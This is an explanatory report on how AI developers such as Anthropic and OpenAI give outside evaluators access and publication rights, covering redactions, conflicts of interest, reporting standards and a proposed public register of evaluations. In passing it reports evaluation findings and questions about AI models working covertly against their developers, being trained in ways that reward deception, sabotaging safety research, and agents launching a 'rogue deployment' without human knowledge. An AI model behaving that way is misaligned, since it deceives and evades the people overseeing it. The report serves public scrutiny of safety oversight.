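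Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that existing disclosure rules miss the pressure on evaluators who hope a developer will hire them or invite them back. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gets a job offer from the company during an evaluation and fears that a harsh report would lose them both the job and any future invitations. The evaluator could still truthfully answer no to the AEF-1 checklist's question about whether staff currently work for the developer. Bak-Coleman also reports that one evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".

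The pressure has limits because evaluators depend on their reputation, and a developer gains little from the approval of an organisation that everyone thinks will approve anything. METR's published criticism of Anthropic has probably made METR's own favourable verdicts more valuable. But reputation works as a check only if someone eventually finds out that an evaluator was too lenient, and confidentiality makes that less likely.

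### How often developers suppress bad results

No published source shows how often developers suppress adverse findings, so the 45% in the invented example could be far too low or far too high. About 19% of the published findings counted in the Belfer Center study were evidence of a possible hazard, but the suppression rate can't be worked out from that figure. If adverse findings are as likely as others to reach the public, about 19% of all findings are adverse, while if they are half as likely, the share is about 32%.

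Calculating a suppression rate would require a list of all completed evaluations and their results, including the unpublished ones. Developers have such lists for their own models and evaluators for their own work, but an NDA may forbid an evaluator from sharing even the total number. The list also wouldn't show whether an evaluator had softened a report before the developer read it, because that report would be listed as published and reassuring.

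## Publication rights when evaluators work inside the company

Most external evaluators study a model from outside the company, through an interface the developer controls. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with much the same access as employees. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, talk directly to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

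Evaluators can't answer some questions from a model's outputs. With an API, they can measure how often a model deceives people in a test, but they have to look at how it was trained to find out whether the developer accidentally rewarded deception. An outside test also can't show what a model has done while working inside the company, sometimes months before its release.

This access makes it harder for evaluators and developers to agree on what can be published. An evaluator who tests a finished model through an API mostly learns what customers will soon be able to find out themselves. An embedded evaluator learns how the developer trains its models, how capable its unreleased models are and which methods work best, all of which would be very valuable to competitors. Suppose a new training method makes a model better at hiding its intentions. A report can't explain the danger without giving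 some idea of the method. If the developer cuts that passage, it protects a real secret, but readers won't know why the evaluator reached its verdict.

### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on September 12, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

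Neither phrase covers whether the evaluator can publish its evidence. An evaluator can publish its key findings without the facts behind them, and it can have full editorial independence over a report even after the developer has removed half the data. Much of the dispute that followed was about this omission.

Outsiders soon asked for firmer terms. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, said the companies' transparency measures were good but depended entirely on their goodwill (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

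On September 22 OpenAI published a document setting out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote it. The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or using it internally. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. They would also test the safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means partial knowledge of how a system works.

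OpenAI wants assessors to have enough access to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. But one of the principles gives developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and developers may also request redactions. Time for a fix makes sense if the finding is a way to break a model's safeguards, since publishing it early would help attackers, but less sense if the finding is that a company ignored its own safety rules.

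### What the companies asked for in private

On October 13, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies still wanted strict control as late as October 5, more than three weeks after Altman's pledge, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

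The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, though this might make other employees less frank. They also discussed stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That rule would be a relatively small burden if it applied to individuals, but a serious problem if it applied to whole organisations, because few organisations can do this work and METR now works with both companies.

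Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that important intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Even if both sides negotiate in good faith, they may disagree about whether a given fact is mainly intellectual property or mainly information about risk.

Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before determine their own methods and findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. This confirms part of Reuters's account, at least for new evaluators. The claim about established evaluators describes Anthropic's practice better than its contracts. A week after the Reuters report, METR published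 a review over which Anthropic again had a veto but did not use it.

OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts. These terms would improve on those for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post. But small cuts can matter too. METR earlier objected to a survey summary by Anthropic because it left out the word "modest".

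Stan also relays a claim that developers already using a contract that Reuters saw let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would go far beyond anything Anthropic or OpenAI has announced, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. The claim may misdescribe a narrower right, such as publishing conclusions that draw on confidential details.

### Anthropic's terms

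Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

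Anthropic withholds a few types of information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. It reasons that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and might leak something by accident. A leak of the architecture would be damaging, and evaluators seldom need the architecture to assess risk. When they do, staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

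Withholding a secret from evaluators avoids a later argument over publishing it, but the evaluators must then trust Anthropic's opinion that the secret is irrelevant. This seems a reasonable trade-off for architecture, provided that METR gets the approvals when it asks for them.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators get only what they need for a narrow question. Anthropic decides what that is and must approve what they publish.
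- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand the removal of information in certain categories, but evaluators can say publicly whether they thought the cuts were justified.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and the same publication rights as in the second.

Only METR is in the third tier. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage, with less access and narrower publication rights. The company says it eventually wants several evaluators in the top tier, each publishing its own analysis of Anthropic's risks and major decisions.

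Anthropic cannot veto METR's whole report, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the categories it can remove. According to the French headline on Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company would be unable to silence METR's team, but that depends on how narrow the categories are. METR could usually avoid a narrow category, such as direct reproduction of confidential intellectual property, by paraphrasing, while a category such as "information about unreleased models" would let Anthropic remove far more.

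METR can also state publicly what access and information it actually received. This gives readers some way to notice if the arrangement falls short of the announcement, rather than having only Anthropic's description to rely on.

The METR team works under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, is walled off from the team's work. This is stricter than the separation METR already practised. It prevents colleagues who know the subject well from checking the team's reasoning against the confidential evidence, so there may be only six people outside Anthropic who could catch a mistake.

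SecureBio has a more limited role. In July it published a pilot review of the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Although SecureBio didn't work inside the company, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio is now reviewing the same subject in the August report, and Anthropic will consider giving it broader access afterwards.

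### Who pays

Anthropic also works with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty will test models and safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic says neither source of funding exists yet. It is also discussing an arrangement with METR and other nonprofits in which the nonprofits would pay for some trial embedded assessments themselves.

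Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people assigned to the work may feel more dependent, since their part of the business would lose a major customer. If Anthropic must also approve their reports, it controls what the reports say as well as the payment for the work.

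An evaluator that covers its own costs avoids this problem, but it needs donors and can still have personal ties to the developers. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluation groups as too close to the top companies. One lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former employees of the developers are well qualified to evaluate models. Evaluators can be both well qualified and too close to the companies, which is one reason to publish the evidence along with their opinions.

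### OpenAI's terms

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with OpenAI's researchers. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, before the public has them.

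Apollo has published the clearest terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is about 100 person-weeks if they work full time, compared with three or six for METR's tests of monitoring systems. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether strong tests bring out this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

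Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The ban on removing a finding because it is unfavourable is valuable but hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about training will nearly always contain confidential information, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality whatever its motive for a cut. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a cut is probably the stronger protection, because if OpenAI removed the basis of a damaging conclusion, Apollo could say so publicly.

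Under a further condition, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless Apollo can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Without the logs, it would need OpenAI to confirm the story. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge, and an attested claim is more useful to readers because the company has to stand behind it. But it also gives the company control over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect. A refusal reveals more if Apollo can describe it specifically. Readers would have questions if Apollo wrote that "OpenAI declined to attest to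 a claim about monitoring", but they would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined some attestations".

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have reached only a preliminary agreement on the second, another test of monitoring.

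Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be excellent, but it does less to inform the public than Apollo's two reports because its main readers are inside the company.

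The table compares the main arrangements. The Accenture row is based on the assumption that Anthropic's rule for new evaluators covers Accenture, and the last row is based on what OpenAI told Reuters about its general practice.

| Evaluator | Who may publish | What the developer may remove | Who decides on cuts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, without approval | Information in categories set beforehand | Anthropic | METR may fund some of the work; talks continue |
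| SecureBio at Anthropic (July review) | SecureBio, unless Anthropic used its veto | Anthropic could redact or block the review | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture, with approval | Potentially anything | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI makes requests; final say unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | The evaluator, probably without approval of the whole report | Secret details | Probably OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies; unclear for the others |

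Anthropic and OpenAI both use the word "request", but a request from Anthropic is binding once the company decides that a passage belongs to one of the categories. Apollo's summary does not cover what happens if Apollo thinks a request from OpenAI is unreasonable.

### Short of the pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and credits the company for acting voluntarily, but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord on superintelligence, which is plausible, but did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat and hopes that the pilot will be a step towards the full commitment. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

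The criticism of the access seems right. An employee on a risk team can follow a suspicion from one project to another, but an assessor whose access depends on a question agreed beforehand has to ask for more access, and in doing so reveals the suspicion to the company. METR's first assessment covers one training run, so if the worst problem is in another run, METR may have no way to find it.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on publication rights. Amodei made his pledge before Altman did, but Anthropic has kept a right of approval over its newest evaluators. OpenAI's terms let Apollo explain the damage done by cuts. Anthropic's top-tier terms give more access and let METR criticise cuts as unjustified. Neither company lets evaluators make the final decision about what is confidential.

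A narrow first phase also does less damage if it goes badly. That matters because the companies and evaluators have little experience of working this way, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting. But the pledges did not describe a small pilot, and people who heard them in September could reasonably have expected more by November.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

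On October 8, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied misconduct.

An NDA between a developer and an evaluator does not normally let the developer's employees share whatever seems relevant. Employees have their own duties of confidence, and the company decides which information the evaluator should receive. An employee who shares more than the company has approved may breach those duties, even if the evaluator has also promised to keep the information secret.

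Evaluators often don't know what to ask for, so a developer can answer every question truthfully and still leave out a problem that nobody outside the company has heard of. An engineer who says "you should look at the March run" may help more than a large set of documents. Such hints are informal, and the people best placed to give them also risk the most by doing so.

The dismissals could discourage such hints whichever side is right. If the researchers did break the rules, OpenAI enforced an ordinary duty of employment, but their colleagues may still be unsure what they are allowed to say and decide to say nothing. If the researchers did nothing wrong, their colleagues have even more reason to keep quiet. An evaluator would have trouble noticing the effect, since cautious employees still attend meetings and answer questions but stop volunteering information.

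Clear permission would help employees speak openly with evaluators. Under Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues, employees can talk freely outside a few excluded subjects. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also anticipates conversations with staff, and the attestation rule separates what Apollo may hear from what it may publish. That could make employees more willing to speak, because a careless remark won't appear in a report without the company's confirmation. The rule does little for an employee who wants the public to know something OpenAI would rather not confirm.

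### When the evidence is the secret

Two reviews that METR published in the autumn show how much publication rights can matter once an evaluator has seen a company's internal records. The first, published on October 20, concerned misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had begun this review under the older terms. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic removed nothing from the review and that METR changed no conclusions before publication. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training.

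METR also recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information cut from the public version of its report. The private version contained real examples of worrying behaviour. After reading them, METR thought that two ways models might sabotage safety research were more likely than the public version suggested. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) had judged that none of Anthropic's five redactions to its Opus 4.6 report hid much that would help the public understand the risk.

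The November case was more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new models faster than outsiders can assess them.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. It had more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

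Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, composite scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

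A reader therefore can't tell from the benchmark scores alone whether progress had barely changed or nearly tripled. METR based its conclusion partly on other evidence, and says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced for METR's embedded team in October. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended significantly on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

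Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument is better than plain commercial secrecy, because if the danger is that AI development is speeding up, publishing information that speeds it up further would make things worse. But it also means that the cuts come from the evidence that matters most, and the company with the strongest commercial interest in secrecy decides how much to remove.

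The access still gave readers information that they could not have worked out from the public report. Brinsa compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

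In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish both this disagreement and the 1.97 figure, so the company evidently did not use its redaction right to remove everything awkward.

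Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that publishing an evaluator's judgement is not enough. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider can verify. A company may report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught its models to do well on those tests. In Cotra's view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

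Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank examiners holds only in part. Both see secrets they can't publish, and examiners' reports on individual banks are mostly confidential. But examiners apply published rules, and their agencies can order a bank to change. METR has no settled rules to apply and can't order Anthropic to change, so its influence depends largely on persuading people who haven't seen the evidence.

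The case for publishing everything is weak because Anthropic is probably right that some of the evidence would help its competitors. Giving a second evaluator access to the same records would partly substitute for full publication. If two teams working independently both estimated the acceleration at about twofold, readers would have more reason to believe that estimate, and Anthropic would not have to publish more data.

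## Proposed contract terms and reporting standards

A second evaluator helps the public only if its contract lets it publish. Evaluators and researchers have proposed contract terms and reporting rules that would reveal more about engagements, and METR tried several of them in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

### Approving facts instead of reports

The report covered four weeks, from February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

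METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, without asking for approval. In response, it made minor edits to correct details or add information.

For the Frontier Risk Report, a company that disliked one of METR's conclusions could withhold facts that supported it or, early enough, leave the project, but it could not veto the conclusion. The report's main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but lacked the means to make one highly robust. By contrast, OpenAI had to approve the whole text of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

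The process also protected release plans. METR assessed how the companies used AI over a period instead of testing one model before its launch, so rivals could not infer an upcoming release from the report's date.

METR added a redaction statement, a public note on whether any cuts mattered to its conclusions. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If an important cut had gone unexplained, METR would have had to qualify the statement. METR decided which cuts were important, and it admits that this judgment was subjective.

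A redaction statement covers only what the evaluator knew and left out. If a company never told METR about a serious incident, METR could honestly state that nothing important was missing. A single statement for four companies also doesn't show which one asked for the most cuts.

Companies can also be selective about which facts they let evaluators publish. Suppose that METR knows five reassuring facts and five worrying ones about a company's monitoring, and the company approves all the reassuring facts but only one of the worrying ones. METR can still publish a worried conclusion, but it will look alarmist because most of the published facts are reassuring. A redaction statement can correct this impression only if the evaluator may say whether the missing evidence was reassuring or worrying, not just that the company cut something important.

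Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers would have a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrowly defined right to redact. Evaluators would have the final say over everything else, explain whether any redactions affected their conclusions, and could summarise the main terms of their contract. Allowing this summary would be a small concession for the developer, because it contains no trade secrets and would only require dropping the clause that makes the contract's terms confidential.

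### AEF-1

An evaluator negotiating alone may find it hard to insist on such terms, which is one reason for evaluators to agree on them in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, which includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation.

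*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires on access and autonomy. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it meets each part.

| Subject | Condition in AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals; enough time, and enough computing power for exploratory tests | Asks for versions without safety filters, and reports which versions it had and whether its access was too limited |
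| Conflicts of interest | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses potential conflicts | Asks some companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Writes its own report, which the developer reads first to identify confidential business information |
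| Methods and results | The evaluator describes both openly | Reports its tests, tools, settings and results, and how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | The evaluator protects it | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions |

SecureBio also does not let developers remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. This is much stronger than OpenAI's Supplier contract, under which OpenAI can refuse approval for any reason. SecureBio aims to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and it publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

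AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. A developer that rejects its terms can hire someone else, and an evaluator that accepts weaker terms can only say so in its report. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. They also distinguish the freedom to publish from the ability to keep testing. An evaluator can have full control over this year's report and still need the developer's goodwill to test next year's model. A contract could reduce this dependence by promising access to the next several models whatever the evaluator finds, though developers may be reluctant to commit so far ahead.

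The forum's twelve members wrote the standard for judging their own independence, and its rules on conflicts of interest have drawn the sharpest criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that the same names recur on the members' boards and staff lists, and that many of the members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have also funded much AI safety research.

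In a follow-up, Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with rules in other fields. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, but the AEF-1 checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. One contributor to the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies METR was assessing, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits this.

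The rule against control by the developer also doesn't cover control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not prevent the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

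A one-line question about evaluators' jobs over the past four years would easily close the gap about recent jobs, since employment histories are seldom secret. The field is so small that many evaluators would have to answer yes. That would not disqualify them, but readers would know about those jobs.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories at publication, goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. It calls on developers to embed several organisations, to let them say publicly how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company employees', and to help them be open about their access and terms. It would also rule out evaluators that do other significant business with a frontier developer. That condition could exclude some consultancies, which have the staff to do this work on a large scale.

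### Standard forms for reports

Contracts determine what an evaluator may publish, but evaluators and developers also leave out a lot that they are free to include. Standard reporting forms are meant to prevent these omissions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Readers should be able to learn what a test measured, how the developer ran it and how the result influenced the developer's decisions. Staff from METR and SecureBio helped write the paper.

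*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details missing from the others, so the companies could improve their reports by copying one another. All three reports were weak on examples of test material and on elicitation, the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model.

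Elicitation can determine the result. If a model gets one attempt at each question and no search tool, a low score may mean only that the testers made little effort to draw out its abilities. A developer can describe this effort without revealing any questions. It can also illustrate the test with a harmless or retired question.

STREAM improves the description of tests that a developer chooses to report. It can't help readers notice tests the developer left out, and even a complete technical description may contain nothing about the evaluator's contract.

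The audit card proposed by Staufer and colleagues comes closer to the contract. Its six headings cover who the evaluators were, what they tested, their methods, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Evaluators must also justify their choices under each heading. A card for Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 would have recorded two checkpoints, the first of them 12 days before launch, and Apollo's reasons for giving no formal assessment.

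Staufer and colleagues found that most existing reports omit important context, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluators' access to the model. An NDA can cover this information, so an evaluator might have to leave parts of the card blank. Writing "withheld at the developer's request" would at least show readers why the information was missing. It would be better for the contract to state that the card's basic facts, such as dates, versions and funding, are not confidential after launch.

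Government institutes have to decide what to withhold even when no developer objects. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it concerns and in what settings the results apply. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute described the piece as a case for maximum transparency with selective withholding. To prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data, evaluators would withhold test data on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as ways to get past safeguards.

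Neither reason would justify hiding the length of a test or the name of the evaluator. But the Canadian approach is easier for a government body to follow than for a private evaluator, who may also have promised to protect a developer's commercial secrets. The international network of institutes has not settled the matter. The AI Security Institute lists as open questions what evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be.

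Developers seem fairly comfortable with technical disclosure. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports naming the system tested, its access to tools and the software that ran the test. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a working group on making biological evaluation results comparable (NTI, 2026). The group also treats each result as applying to a whole system, including its prompts, tools and safeguards, under a particular test procedure. It uses only public information and general discussion, so it can work without NDAs, but it can't tell outsiders what confidential evaluations found.

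In *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. They want leading developers to get AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year. An AAL-2 audit should be able to reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between a company's stated policies and what it does.

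Readers could use a label of this kind to judge how much an audit was capable of finding, without learning what the auditors saw. A favourable verdict from an AAL-1 audit would deserve less weight than the same verdict from a higher-level audit. But the label describes only the depth of an audit and gives the auditor no right to publish. A company could still commission a thorough audit and withhold an unfavourable report, unless the public already knew that the audit was under way.

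### A register of engagements

A public register could show that an evaluation exists before anyone knows the result. The evaluator or developer would enter each engagement when it starts and later have to add the results or a reason for withholding them. Readers could then count the missing reports instead of estimating their number. They could also see which models had no external evaluation.

None of the standards described above includes such a register. The nearest proposal appears to be the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which calls for a federal body to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. The clearinghouse is meant to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, but if it assigned every audit, it would also have a list of them and could publish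 it with little extra work.

The list would be incomplete, because developers could stay outside the scheme or hire evaluators separately for less formal work. A federal body might also decide not to publish. CAISI reportedly stopped releasing its research in 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists itself worries about growing political influence over American agencies. A private register, such as one run by the AI Evaluator Forum, would avoid that risk but need each developer's permission to list its engagements.

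The most serious objection to a register is that it could reveal release plans. If a March entry showed that METR had started work on an OpenAI model, competitors and investors would expect a launch within weeks. Only a few companies make frontier models, so leaving out the developer's name might not help much.

A sealed entry would mostly solve this problem. The evaluator would write the entry, add a random string of characters and compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. Only the hash would go on the register at first. Nobody could work out the entry from it, but when the evaluator later published the full text, anyone could check that it matched. One possible timetable is:

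| Date | What the public sees | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the engagement | The hash | The developer, the model and the evaluator |
| Launch of the model, or one year after the start | The evaluator, the developer, the dates, the versions tested and the planned methods | The results, the test questions and any trade secrets |
| Three months after that | The results, or a reason for withholding them | The test questions, attack methods and trade secrets |

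The one-year limit would bring cancelled models into the count. If the developer never announced a model, the entry could list it as "an unreleased model". Evaluators would also have to post their hashes through a shared account, perhaps in monthly batches, because a sudden rise in one evaluator's entries would suggest that a launch was near.

Someone would have to notice when an entry stayed sealed past its deadline and ask why. If members posted from a shared account, the forum would need a private record of which member had posted each hash.

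Developers could also avoid a register by renaming the work. METR has described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2 as informal pilots or research collaborations, and a company might describe most of its external testing the same way. The rules would therefore have to define an engagement by what happens, such as an outside organisation receiving a model before the public does.

### What happened with clinical trials

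Medicine has several decades of experience with this problem. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared what drug companies had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what appeared in medical journals. This was possible because companies had to register with the FDA any trial they wanted to use to get a drug approved. The researchers found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the agency's files.

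| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals published 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of the full set of trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

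Journals published 97% of the positive antidepressant trials and 39% of the others in some form. This gap is somewhat wider than the one in the invented example of selective publication of AI evaluations. We can't infer the rate for AI from these trials, but they show that a gap this large can last for years in a heavily regulated industry without most readers noticing.

A list of trials would have revealed the 23 unpublished ones. To identify the 11 that journals presented as positive when the FDA disagreed, readers would also have needed to know what the researchers originally planned to measure, because a trial that fails on its main measure may succeed on a minor one.

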